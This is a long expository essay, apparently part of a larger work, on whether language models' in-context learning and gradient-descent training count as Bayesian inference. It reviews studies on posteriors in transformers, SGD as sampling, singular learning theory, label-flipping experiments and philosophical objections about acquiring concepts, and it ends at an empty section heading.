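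Being Bayesian on average is also a weaker defence than it seems. Chlon and colleagues average over the orders of the examples in the prompt, while Falck and colleagues' simplest check averages over many generated continuations and still finds drift. A model could do well on the first measure and badly on the second. A user also normally gets the forecast for only one order. The resulting loss was about 0.002 nats per question on an exam benchmark (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but 0.104 nats per token when Qwen 2.5 7B answered factual questions from several pieces of evidence. Llama 3.1 8B lost only a tenth as much on the same questions.

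### Inside large models

In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, a follow-up to their work on small networks, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) looked for similar internal patterns in Pythia, Phi-2, Llama 3 and Mistral models. They do not claim that these models compute true posteriors for natural language. They examined value vectors, which contain the information that attention passes between positions. On prompts from a single subject, such as mathematics, one or two directions accounted for about 70 to 95 percent of the variation in the last layer's value vectors. A vector's position along the main direction correlated strongly with the entropy of the next-token prediction.

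This correlation is weak evidence of a posterior. The model computes its forecast directly from the last layer, so that layer must contain whatever makes the forecast confident or uncertain, however the network arrived at it. Agarwal and colleagues also used prompts that label words such as "happy" as positive or negative, for which they could calculate a posterior under a simple model. As the number of examples grew, the vectors moved along the same direction in step with the calculated uncertainty. But removing this direction from Pythia-410M did not correspondingly damage its Bayesian-like behaviour. They conclude that the direction is a readout of uncertainty, and that the computation does not have to pass through it. These results support, at most, the claim that the models encode how uncertain they are.

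Chlon and colleagues found better evidence for encoding in Qwen 2.5 7B. A linear probe recovered the symbol counts almost perfectly. Transplanting the relevant part of the internal vectors from one prompt to another restored 85 to 88 percent of the difference in output between the prompts, while random transplants of the same size had almost no effect. For a coin of unknown bias, the counts determine the posterior, so here the network encodes the necessary information and uses it.

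Developers can also train a model to be more Bayesian. In *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference over User Preference States?*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2024) found that Google's Gemma 2 got no better at inferring a user's preferences as it received more information. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) then developed a remedy in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) describe it in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* as training models to mimic the predictions of an ideal Bayesian model.

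In the training task, the assistant recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. After each round the user reveals which flight they preferred, so the assistant can infer how much they care about each feature. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of Gemma 2 9B. The version trained on a Bayesian assistant's recommendations agreed with that assistant 84 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for a version trained on the users' true choices. The original model did little better than the one third expected by chance.

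A Bayesian teacher, which sometimes guesses wrong, trains a language model better than a teacher that always gives the right answer. A likely reason is that training is limited. In the early rounds, the true choice depends on preferences that nobody could yet infer, whereas the Bayesian recommendation depends only on the evidence so far. With unlimited training, the true choices should lead to much the same recommendations, because the posterior predictive gives the lowest log loss.

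Tsvilodub and colleagues also found that linear probes recovered the Bayesian posterior more accurately from the internal vectors of the Bayes-trained version than from those of the version trained on true choices. Inserting a different prior into the Bayes-trained version's vectors influenced its recommendations, though no single layer or token accounted for the whole effect. Transferring its encoded beliefs to the other version raised that version's agreement with the Bayesian assistant, but not to the Bayes-trained version's level.

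This is good evidence that training can make a large model encode a posterior and partly rely on it. The evidence that the model updates the posterior internally is much weaker. The probes recovered the posteriors before and after a new choice, but the experiments did not trace how the network gets from one to the other. Probe accuracy also did not predict how closely the model's recommendation probabilities matched the Bayesian ones.

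## Whether training a network is itself Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference within a prompt is about the coin, task or author behind the text, whereas Bayesian inference through training would be about the network's own weights or functions. Either could occur without the other. For example, an engineer could set a network's weights by hand so that it counts heads and tails and forecasts like a Bayesian without any training.

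Log loss makes a Bayesian reading of training natural. If L(w) is the average loss of a network with weights w on N training tokens, measured with natural logarithms, the network gives the whole training set a probability of e^(−N L(w)). This is the likelihood of w, so by Bayes' rule the posterior is proportional to

P(w) × e^(−N L(w)),

where P(w) is a prior over weights, such as the distribution from which engineers draw the random starting weights.

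Nobody can compute this posterior for a large network. Engineers instead use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss on a small random batch of examples. The random choice of batch adds a little noise to each step. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains that gradient descent with the right amount of random noise would eventually visit each setting of the weights in proportion to its posterior probability. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that engineers can tune SGD so that the noise from its batches has roughly this effect. They normally tune it for low loss instead, so only experiments can show how closely ordinary training resembles sampling from a posterior.

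Bayes' rule also describes the goal of some later training. In reinforcement learning, developers often penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) shows that the ideal probability of an answer y is then proportional to π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β), where π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model, r(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The starting model acts as the prior and the reward term replaces the likelihood. If two answers start out equally probable, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5, the rewarded answer should end up with a probability of 88 percent. But a reward need not be evidence that an answer is true, and the formula describes the ideal result of training, not the steps towards it.

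### Which functions training finds

One way to test whether training is Bayesian inference is to train many networks and count how often they learn each function. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reported that two variants of SGD found individual functions about as often as Bayesian sampling would. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, extended the comparison to images, film reviews and other data. For a function f that fits the training set S perfectly, they define P_B(f | S) as the probability of getting f by drawing weights at random and discarding every draw that makes a mistake on S. They define P_SGD(f | S) as the probability that training from random starting weights ends at f.

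In the main experiment, a network learned from 10,000 handwritten digits to tell odd numbers from even ones. Mingard and colleagues identified each function by the labels it gave to 100 further images, which allows about 10³⁰ functions. They trained the network a million times with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Drawing weights at random would have taken far too long, so they estimated the posterior with a Gaussian process, which is exact for infinitely wide networks, and drew a million samples from it. Both methods produced the same 913 functions in 97.70 percent of the SGD runs and 99.96 percent of the Bayesian samples. A function's probabilities under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten.

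Mingard and colleagues conclude that networks generalise well mainly because a network with random weights is far more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one. On this view, SGD has smaller effects, which depend on settings such as the batch size.

The agreement is less remarkable than the number of possible functions makes it seem. Both methods got fewer than two of the 100 images wrong on average, and errors on different images were nearly independent. Two methods that merely tended to misclassify the same images would therefore agree about hundreds of functions. Agreement was not inevitable, though, because an idealised version of gradient descent, with infinitely wide layers and infinitesimal steps, missed functions that made up about a third of SGD's results.

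Later theory has narrowed the claim. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) analyses a model in which SGD ends up on a line in the space of weights while the posterior spreads over the whole space, so the KL divergence between them is infinite. This is compatible with Mingard and colleagues' findings. Because many settings of the weights compute the same function, two very different distributions over weights can give the same distribution over functions.

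Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model SGD as a particle diffusing through a porous material. In this model, after long training with large batches, SGD settles locally into a tempered posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to a power so that the evidence counts for more or less than it would under Bayes' rule. The power depends on how easily SGD can reach a region of parameter space. They propose this as an explanation of Mingard and colleagues' result.

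### Why simpler solutions carry more posterior weight

The prior over weights has no term for simplicity, so something else must favour simple functions. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe set out in 2009, explains that preference by the volume of weight space around each solution.

Suppose two solutions, each with two weights, x and y, fit the data equally well. Near the first, the extra loss is x² + y², so both weights must be close to their best values. Near the second, it is x², so y can have any value within some range. The weights with an extra loss below ε form a disc of area πε around the first solution and a strip of width 2√ε around the second. With N training examples, the posterior mostly excludes weights whose extra loss is much above 1/N. When N rises from 100 to 10,000, the disc's area shrinks by a factor of 100 but the strip's by a factor of only 10, so the second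 solution's posterior probability rises tenfold relative to the first's.

In general, the volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. It is 1 for the disc and 1/2 for the strip. *Math for AI safety* (2026) stresses that "simpler" in this theory means a smaller λ, not fewer weights. Leaving out smaller terms, the logarithm of a solution's posterior weight is

−N L − λ ln N.

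The first term rewards a good fit and the second penalises complexity. Suppose a complex solution has a loss per example 0.001 lower than a simple one's, but a λ 5 higher. The posterior favours the simple solution until N reaches about 55,000, then favours the complex one, because N grows faster than ln N.

This result is about Bayesian learning, and it is less certain that it applies to SGD. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) says the theory has been verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but that its connection to SGD is only a conjecture. Researchers have found that estimates of λ near a network's current weights jump at certain moments in training, as new internal structure forms. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats each point in training as a local Bayesian model, with a prior centred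 on the current weights, and samples around them. This measures the region around the current weights, so it isn't evidence that training itself samples from a posterior.

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, sees little reason in advance to expect SGD to prefer solutions with a small λ, but suggests a mechanism that could make it do so. For example, the loss x⁴y² is zero wherever x or y is zero. It rises more slowly away from the line x = 0, where λ is 1/4, than away from the line y = 0, where λ is 1/2. In Larsson's analysis, gradient descent with random noise and tiny steps that starts on the line y = 0 drifts along it until it meets the line x = 0, and then stays there. The analysis assumes noise of equal strength in all directions and excludes some common kinds of network. Larsson hasn't proved that this noisy descent converges to the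 predicted process.

### The task-diversity threshold

Transformers that learn in context allow a more precise test because researchers can calculate the competing solutions exactly. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task is a list of eight hidden coefficients. The network receives up to 16 examples, each consisting of eight numbers and their sum weighted by the coefficients, plus noise, and has to predict the sums. The researchers drew a fixed set of tasks from a bell curve and trained the network only on these.

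The best predictor for the training data is the posterior predictive whose prior covers only the training tasks. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer performed like this predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression, which is the Bayesian predictor for coefficients drawn from the whole bell curve and works just as well on new tasks.

Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 training tasks. Below it, more training on the same tasks made the network specialise in them, while above it, more training made the network behave more like ridge regression, even though specialising would have given a lower training loss. They called the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because it departs from the exact Bayesian predictor for the training tasks. A blurred memory of those tasks doesn't explain the departure, since the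 transformer did better on new tasks than a predictor that blurs the training tasks by the best possible amount.

Below the threshold, a network can also come close to ridge regression early in training and later move away from it, as Panwar and colleagues had noticed. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) explains this with singular learning theory. Training favours ridge regression at first because it is simpler, then favours the specialised solution once there is enough evidence for its lower loss. The paper's estimates of λ support this account.

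### A posterior over two predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the same trade-off into numerical predictions. They trained transformers on three kinds of task:

- Urns: each urn contains several types of ball in fixed proportions, and the network sees a series of draws and forecasts the next.
- Regression: the network predicts sums from hidden coefficients, as in Raventós and colleagues' experiment.
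- Classification: the network sees noisy items with labels of 0 or 1, then one of the items again, and has to give its label.

In each case, they drew D tasks from a wider distribution and trained the network only on those. They compared its forecasts with two posterior predictives. The memorising predictor has a prior over the D training tasks, and the generalising predictor has a prior over the distribution they came from:

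M(x | c) = Σ p(w | c) f_w(x), summed over the training tasks w,

G(x | c) = ∫ p(w | c) f_w(x) dw, over all possible tasks w.

Here c is the context and f_w(x) is the probability that task w gives to x. The memorising predictor resembles the coin forecaster who allows only biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and the generalising predictor resembles the one with a uniform prior.

Wurgaft and colleagues propose that a trained transformer's forecast is a weighted average, p M + (1 − p) G, in which p is the posterior probability that training has given to the memorising predictor. Its odds are

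ln [p / (1 − p)] = γ N^(1−α) (L_G − L_M) − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β),

where N is the amount of training, L_G and L_M are the two predictors' average losses on the training tasks, and K_G and K_M are their complexities. To estimate complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and data that each predictor needs and measured the size of the result. The memorising predictor has to store every task, so its complexity grows with D.

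The formula's only free parameters are α, β and γ. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them to the networks' forecasts at some combinations of training time and task diversity, then used the formula to predict the forecasts at others. They repeated this for networks of different widths and for other variations, producing 72 maps. On average, the formula explained 97 percent of the variation in the regression forecasts, had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the networks' forecasts for urns, and matched 92 percent of their classifications.

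The formula fits a whole map of training conditions with only three parameters, and it also predicts conditions outside the fit, which is good evidence for it. But the fitted parameters differ between settings, and one of them, β, measures how strongly the prior favours simplicity. Part of the prior is therefore fitted to the behaviour it is meant to explain. For instance, the fit required a smaller β for wider networks because they memorised more.

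The formula also predicts when a network will switch from generalising to memorising. The odds are even when

N* = [ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ (L_G − L_M))]^(1/(1−α)).

As D grows, the numerator rises because there is more to store, and the denominator falls because a large set of tasks resembles the full distribution. If α were 0.5, doubling the numerator and halving the denominator would delay the switch sixteenfold. In the urn experiments, the switching time did grow faster than linearly with D, although the networks with the latest switches moved towards memorising more slowly than predicted.

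On this account, a network above Raventós and colleagues' threshold generalises because switching to memorisation would take impractically long. In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks kept moving slowly towards the memorising predictor even at high diversity. But Raventós and colleagues had trained small networks on regression for up to two million steps and found them still approaching ridge regression, the generalising predictor. The drift towards memorisation could be too slow to detect there, or networks may behave differently on the two tasks.

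Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the label "non-Bayesian", because a Bayesian learner whose prior favours simplicity can choose the generalising predictor. They are right that the label depends on the prior. Raventós and colleagues' narrower claim still stands, because they compared the network with a Bayesian predictor that used a prior over the training tasks, and the two didn't match.

### A single network and a single path

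A posterior is a distribution over many settings of the weights, but training ends with one. Suppose the settings that classify a certain digit as odd have 70 percent of the posterior probability. A Bayesian would give "odd" a probability of 70 percent, while a single trained network might confidently classify the digit as even. Mingard and colleagues' results suggest at most that training resembles drawing one sample from the posterior. *From Global to Local* (2025) notes that researchers who want to measure uncertainty in the weights first train a network in the ordinary way, then sample other weights near the trained ones. Wurgaft and colleagues' transformers combine two predictors in one network, but that is much less than averaging over all possible weights.

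Gradient descent also doesn't conditionalise. When Bayesians conditionalise on new evidence, they give each hypothesis the probability it previously had assuming that evidence. Reading the same document a second time therefore changes nothing, whereas SGD moves the weights again whenever an example is repeated. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula differs from strict Bayesian inference in another way. A strict Bayesian's evidence would grow in proportion to the amount of training, N, but theirs grows as N^(1−α), so if α were 0.5, a hundred times as much training would provide only ten times as much evidence. They therefore call in-context learning approximately Bayesian, given a bias towards simplicity and inefficient use of data. *Math for AI safety* cites Khan and Rue's derivation of SGD and many other training methods as approximations of a single Bayesian rule, but the derivation doesn't establish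 how good the approximation is for a particular network.

A formula can correctly predict the path of training without describing its mechanism. Carroll and colleagues mention a simplified model of classification in which a network learns to use the context faster than it memorises labels, and memorising can later take over. This process could produce the same switch without any trade-off between loss and complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain how training implements the trade-off or how the network combines the two predictors.

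Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, examine the mechanism directly, for a single attention head. They derive how one training step changes the score sᵢⱼ, which determines how much position i attends to position j:

Δsᵢⱼ = −η aᵢⱼ (bᵢⱼ − b̄ᵢ).

Here η is the step size, aᵢⱼ is the current attention, bᵢⱼ measures how much the loss would increase if i attended more to j, and b̄ᵢ is the average of bᵢⱼ over the positions i attends to. Attention therefore shifts towards positions that are more helpful than average. The information at each position also changes to correct the errors of the positions that use it most, so those positions attend to it even more.

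They compare this loop to expectation–maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between assigning data to groups and adjusting the groups, but they call the comparison interpretive. Expectation–maximisation also produces a single estimate rather than a posterior. They propose that ordinary gradient descent builds networks that are Bayesian in context, although gradient descent is not itself Bayesian.

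Their experiment does little to support this. They trained one attention head to predict a sequence of eight symbols, either with the same step size for all weights or with a step size ten times larger for the weights that produce the value vectors. The second version reached the first's final loss in 430 steps instead of 1,000. But that loss was 2.06, and guessing uniformly among eight symbols gives ln 8, or 2.08, so the first version had barely begun to learn. The larger steps alone could explain why the second was faster.

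## What in-context learning shares with human learning

Bayesian updating changes a system's forecasts in response to evidence, whether within a prompt or through training. Ordinary learning usually involves more than that. Someone who learns to identify mushrooms sorts them differently because of the examples they have seen. They remember the differences the next autumn and can apply them in another forest. They may also learn a new concept, such as a spore print, and they choose which mushrooms to inspect. They may need only a few dozen specimens to learn from.

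Human learning doesn't always meet all these conditions. A student who crams for an exam and forgets everything within a week has still learned something. So it is more useful to ask which of the conditions a language model meets than whether it "really" learns. Definitions of in-context learning don't help much. *Nested Learning* (2025), for example, defines it as a model's ability to adapt to and learn from a context, which already assumes that the model learns.

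### Recognising a task or learning a new one

In-context learning obviously depends on the prompt, but it might depend on the wrong part of it. Suppose a prompt pairs film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative". A model could learn from the pairs which reviews get which label. It could also just recognise that this is a sentiment task and apply what it knows from pretraining. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call these task learning and task recognition. Researchers can separate them by changing the labels in the examples and scoring the model's answers:

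| Labels in the examples | If the model only recognises the task | If the model learns the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accurate | Accurate |
| Random | Accurate | Close to guessing |
| Arbitrary symbols, such as "foo" and "bar" | Close to guessing | Accurate |
| Flipped, scored against the true labels | Accurate | Nearly always wrong |

The random-label experiment by Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, suggested that models use examples to recognize tasks they already know. Random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all the models. Labels that were always wrong often did little harm either. In classification tasks, MetaICL kept 92 percent of the benefit of correct examples, although GPT-J did nearly 10 percent worse. GPT-J was also better at arithmetic with numbers that were common in its pretraining text, which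 Stanford AI Lab mentions as another sign of recognition. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, similarly argue from theory that if the pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks, in-context learning is more about identifying a task than about learning it.

However, accuracy doesn't measure how much probability a model gives the right answer. If random labels lower that probability from 0.95 to 0.6, the model still answers correctly, but its log loss rises from 0.07 bits to 0.74. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) therefore measured probabilities. Random labels made the predictions of the largest model tested, LLaMA-2 70B, worse on all nine tasks, and the effect grew with the number of examples. Min and colleagues had mostly used 16 examples and only one model with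 more than 20 billion weights.

Pan and colleagues also found that model size can affect in-context learning. With random labels, accuracy stayed about the same regardless of model size or the number of examples. With arbitrary symbols as labels, accuracy rose with both. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with symbols as with the ordinary labels.

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped the labels on the examples in the prompt. The accuracy of one large OpenAI model fell from 90.3 percent to 22.5 percent; reversing every answer would have given 9.7 percent. The original GPT-3 models fell only to chance. Training models to follow instructions made them worse at reversing labels, but *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training on arbitrary labels restored the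 ability, although that training included no flipped labels.

Small models still had trouble with flipped labels in 2025. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that about 52 percent of their answers on two sets of film reviews matched the flipped labels, which is about what guessing would give. The paper also reports a "semantic override rate" of zero, but that figure is uninformative because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible.

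Recognition and learning also seem to use partly different mechanisms. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) found that some attention heads move a model's internal vectors towards the set of possible labels, while others turn them towards the correct label within that set. According to *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024), the two abilities compete during pretraining, and models in which they compete more strongly are worse at in-context learning.

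The content of the examples changes what large models predict, so they can do more than recognise a task, but how much more is less clear. A model that learns to write "foo" for bad reviews has learned a new name for an old distinction. Pan and colleagues admit that their models may be mapping the symbols back to concepts from pretraining, which would be an advanced form of recognition. Kossen and colleagues offer better evidence of new learning. They gave LLaMA-2 models private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked who had written each one. The models can't have seen these two people's messages before, yet they did significantly better than guessing. They may still have relied on familiar features such as punctuation and length.

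Bayes' rule covers both recognising and learning. A forecaster who knows that a coin has a bias of 0.2 or 0.8 only has to recognise which coin it is, while one with a uniform prior has to estimate a bias that could be anything from 0 to 1. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) makes roughly this distinction, using "real learning" for cases where a model infers a function from a continuous or combinatorial range of possibilities instead of choosing from a fixed set of skills. On this view, recognising and learning differ in how many hypotheses there are and how finely they divide up the possibilities, so proving that a model is Bayesian would not show which of the two it does.

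### Transfer to new cases

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, starts from a definition in computational learning theory. A learner has learned a task if its error rate on new examples is very likely to stay below some limit, even when the new examples come from a different distribution than the old ones. Nothing in this requires a change of weights, so in-context learning can qualify. It is a demanding standard, because the usual version of the theory takes the new examples from the same distribution.

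De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and two smaller models on nine tasks, such as deciding whether a string of digits has an even number of zeros. The tasks used artificial symbols to prevent the models from relying on what they had learned in training. Accuracy was generally highest with 50 to 100 examples, far more than the handful that people usually associate with in-context learning. With that many examples, replacing the instructions with random words hardly affected accuracy.

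De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning, but not a robust form of it. Transfer between tasks was uneven. The best average accuracy was 94 percent for finding a pattern in a string but only 63 percent for checking a path through a maze, although the same simple kind of machine can solve both. Accuracy also fell as the test cases became less like the examples, and it fell more than three times as steeply when the models wrote out their reasoning as when they saw only examples.

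That seems fair for these models. De Wynter also reports that conventional methods such as decision trees beat the models' average performance in half of the tasks, but the comparison is uneven because those methods trained on 2,000 examples and the prompts contained at most 100. The study left out reasoning models, which De Wynter expects to do better but have similar weaknesses.

Real contexts contain much more than pairs of inputs and labels. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 long contexts containing new knowledge, such as the legal system of an invented country or the manual for an unfamiliar product. With the context, ten models solved 17.2 percent of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent. Without it, a model solved less than 1 percent, so nearly all of this success must come from the context. The models did worst, at 11.8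 percent, when they had to discover a law in experimental data or work within a simulated environment. GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what the latest models can do.

The text contained the answers that the models missed. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5 percent of the requirements it examined to the task or its context. It also tested twelve existing methods for helping models learn from a context, and they did little better than giving the model the whole text.

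A model can represent something new without being able to use it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, assigned unrelated words to the squares of a hidden grid and gave models the words from a long random walk across it, so that each word was followed by a neighbour. The models' internal vectors came to reflect the grid. The models then had to work out a rule, such as moving two squares down, from several examples and apply it to another word. Four open models mostly failed. Their best accuracy on a four-by-four grid was about 40 percent, but some exceeded 75 percent when the prompt included every word's coordinates. They could evidently work out the rule but couldn't apply it to the grid they had encoded. Leading commercial models with a reasoning mode did better, though not reliably.

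### Keeping what was learned

Pretraining meets the retention condition because its effects stay in the weights. In-context learning doesn't meet it on its own, but some systems store text from earlier sessions and put it back into the prompt.

Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* tests whether AI systems improve with experience. It has six sequences of related tasks, 301 in all, and rewards systems that apply what they learned earlier in a sequence. With GPT-5.4, plain in-context learning earned a higher average reward (0.189) than a dedicated memory program called Mem0 (0.148) or a notepad (0.104).

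Whether stored text counts as retention depends on what we consider the learner to be. A person with severe amnesia who manages by reading a diary every morning benefits from experience, but we would hesitate to say that they remember it. Similarly, a model can meet the retention condition together with its stored text, but on its own it would have to be trained again.

### The fixed hypothesis space

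Acquiring new concepts is the hardest condition for any Bayesian account of learning. When a Bayesian learns that E is true, the probability of any proposition A becomes

P(A | E) = P(A ∩ E) / P(E),

where A ∩ E means that both are true. This redistributes probability over propositions that the learner already had. If A started with a probability of zero, it stays there, and if A was not among the propositions at all, the rule can't add it. Bayes' rule can explain why a learner comes to favour one hypothesis over another, but it can't explain where the hypotheses came from or what gives them their content.

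An in-context learner that predicts optimally for a limited set of training tasks treats every new prompt as one of those tasks. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026), a simple learner trained on 16 tasks got steadily better at them. Its error on new tasks fell at first, then rose because the learner was approaching the ideal Bayesian predictor for the original 16. The transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained on many thousands of tasks avoided this rise in error, but only by departing from the ideal predictor for their training tasks.

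The philosopher Jerry Fodor turned the same point into a paradox about humans. Suppose a child learns the concept of red by forming and testing hypotheses. The correct hypothesis would be something like "these things are all red". But a child who can formulate that already has the concept, so testing it can't be how they acquired it. The argument applies only to basic concepts, not to those that people can build from others, as they can build "bachelor" from "unmarried" and "man". Wu (2026) notes in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* that Fodor did allow experience to produce new concepts, but not through hypothesis testing.

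Hierarchical Bayesian models are a partial reply, because they also learn their priors. Suppose a learner considers two general ideas equally likely: either each bag of marbles contains a single colour, black or white with equal probability, or each bag is an even mixture of the two. The learner draws four marbles from each of three bags, and the four from each bag match. Drawing four marbles of a given colour has a probability of 1/2 under the single-colour idea and 1/16 under the mixture idea, so each bag favours the single-colour idea by 8 to 1, and the three together favour it by 512 to 1. If the first marble from a fourth bag is black, the learner can be 99.9 percent sure the next one will be too. Without the earlier bags, the figure would have been 75 percent.

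Wu explains that Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum showed in 2007 how observations of several categories can teach a learner what to expect of a new one. This answers the complaint that Bayesians are stuck with arbitrary priors, but not Fodor's objection, because the model had the ideas of a bag and a colour from the start.

A 2011 model by Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum begins with a symbol that has no meaning. As the model learns laws connecting the symbol to other things, the symbol comes to represent an intervention, an action that changes something from outside. Wu calls this genuine learning of a concept's role and the strongest challenge to the view that causal concepts must be supplied in advance. But the model also starts with logical resources and with detectors for cues such as one object launching another. Other Bayesian theories let a learner add hypotheses as it learns, but adding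 one is a separate step from conditioning on evidence.

Pretraining escapes the argument in one respect. Gradient descent changes the network's weights, which may produce internal features that nobody put there, rather than distributing probability over hypotheses the network can already formulate. The network's design does fix in advance which functions it could ever compute, but the set of states a human brain could ever be in is fixed too. The argument is damaging only if the learner can already think of the hypotheses.

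### Wu's argument from Hume

Wu applies this criticism to judgements about causes, using the philosopher David Hume's account of them. When one billiard ball hits another, we see the second ball move, but we don't see any power that forces it to move. After many similar collisions, the mind passes by habit from the impact to the expected movement. Hume thought that we feel this passage, and that the feeling is the source of our idea that a cause makes its effect necessary. From this account, Wu derives three conditions that Bayesian updating leaves unexplained:

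- Experiential grounding: the learner gets the content of the idea from experience, which for Hume means from the felt transition.
- General organization: the learner can compare cases in the relevant respect and bring the right ones to mind when needed.
- Belief: the learner takes the claim to be true instead of merely calculating with it, as a scientist might with a model they know to be false.

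One of Wu's examples shows that a correct posterior does not guarantee correct answers. A hidden rule either leaves a digit, 0 or 1, unchanged or switches it to the other, and a single example reveals which. Two programs both update correctly from 50 percent to certainty and report the right probability when asked. Only one uses that probability to classify new digits. The other always leaves the digit unchanged, so it is wrong every time the rule is to switch. Lepori and colleagues' open models have a similar problem with their grids.

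Wu accepts that the small transformers Agarwal and colleagues tested come very close to exact Bayesian forecasts, that their attention is a partial counterpart to bringing relevant cases to mind, and that texts can convey reliable causal knowledge. But Wu denies that any of this explains how a model acquired the content of a causal judgement, or proves that the model believes that content or can use it generally. Wu also denies that accurate forecasting shows that training is Bayesian inference about the weights.

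Wu leaves open whether language models have the idea of causal necessity. A model could in principle get the idea from feeling its own habitual transitions, perhaps between words, and then apply it to other things. Wu doesn't settle whether any model feels such transitions.

The claim that updating is insufficient is convincing, partly because it is modest. Bayes' rule takes hypotheses as its input, so something else has to provide them. General organization is also a useful condition, since researchers can test it by changing the task or altering a model's internal states. Experiential grounding is much more doubtful because it requires accepting Hume's view that the idea of necessity comes from a feeling. Wu acknowledges that someone who thinks a concept gets its meaning from its role in reasoning can reject that view. Comparing forecasts could not settle the dispute.

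### Whether children meet the same conditions

Experiments can't establish experiential grounding in infants either. Wu cites a 1987 study by Leslie and Keeble, in which infants watched one object launch another. The infants reacted more to a reversal of the two roles when the launch was immediate than when it was delayed. This is good evidence that infants organise such events early in life, but it doesn't show what they feel. People have the relevant feelings themselves, so they assume that children do too.

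Bayesian models of childhood learning also have trouble explaining how a learner acquires new concepts. Many children can recite "one, two, three" before they know what the words mean. The psychologist Susan Carey holds that such words start as placeholders, which children fill with meaning by analogy and by building models. In 2012 Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman described a Bayesian learner that searches for small programs to represent what number words mean and tests them against evidence. Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield agreed that this was computationally feasible, but disputed that the learner gained a fundamentally new kind of concept.

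In Wu's view, whether the model acquired new number concepts depends on what it means to have a concept. If a learner already has every concept it could build from its basic ones, the model acquired nothing. The model did acquire the number concepts if having a concept means being able to use it. This second standard is closer to how people talk about children, since nobody would say a toddler already has the concept of seventeen because it can be built from simpler ones. By that standard, pretraining also produces new concepts, because a network with random weights can't use any. In-context learning meets the standard only in part, because models sometimes form a new structure from a prompt and then fail to use it.

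The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik sees a sharper contrast between how children and language models get their evidence, a view her coauthor Henry Farrell describes in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* (Programmable Mutter). Children explore the world, try things out, and correct their ideas based on what happens, while language models learn from text written by people who have already done the exploring. According to Gopnik and colleagues, this is why children are better at discovering new causal relationships, and why language models resemble writing or libraries more than independent minds.

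During pretraining, engineers choose the text, and the network's predictions have no influence on what it reads next. A finished model can choose some of its evidence. In the ProteinWorld problems of Filbry and colleagues, models chose which experiments to run, and the best of them, when they used reasoning, did as well as exact Bayesian calculation. But they chose from six experiments described in the prompt, whereas a child who drops a spoon to see what happens has to come up with the experiment.

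Language models also train on far more words than a child hears. A child who heard 50,000 words a day would have heard fewer than 200 million by the age of ten, while pretraining often uses trillions. In-context learning can need only a few examples, but it depends on that earlier training, much as an adult who learns a new card game in five minutes depends on having played others. Counting words also leaves out much of what a child learns from, including what they see and touch, as well as whatever evolution built into the brain.

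## Whether learning to predict can yield causal knowledge and new ideas

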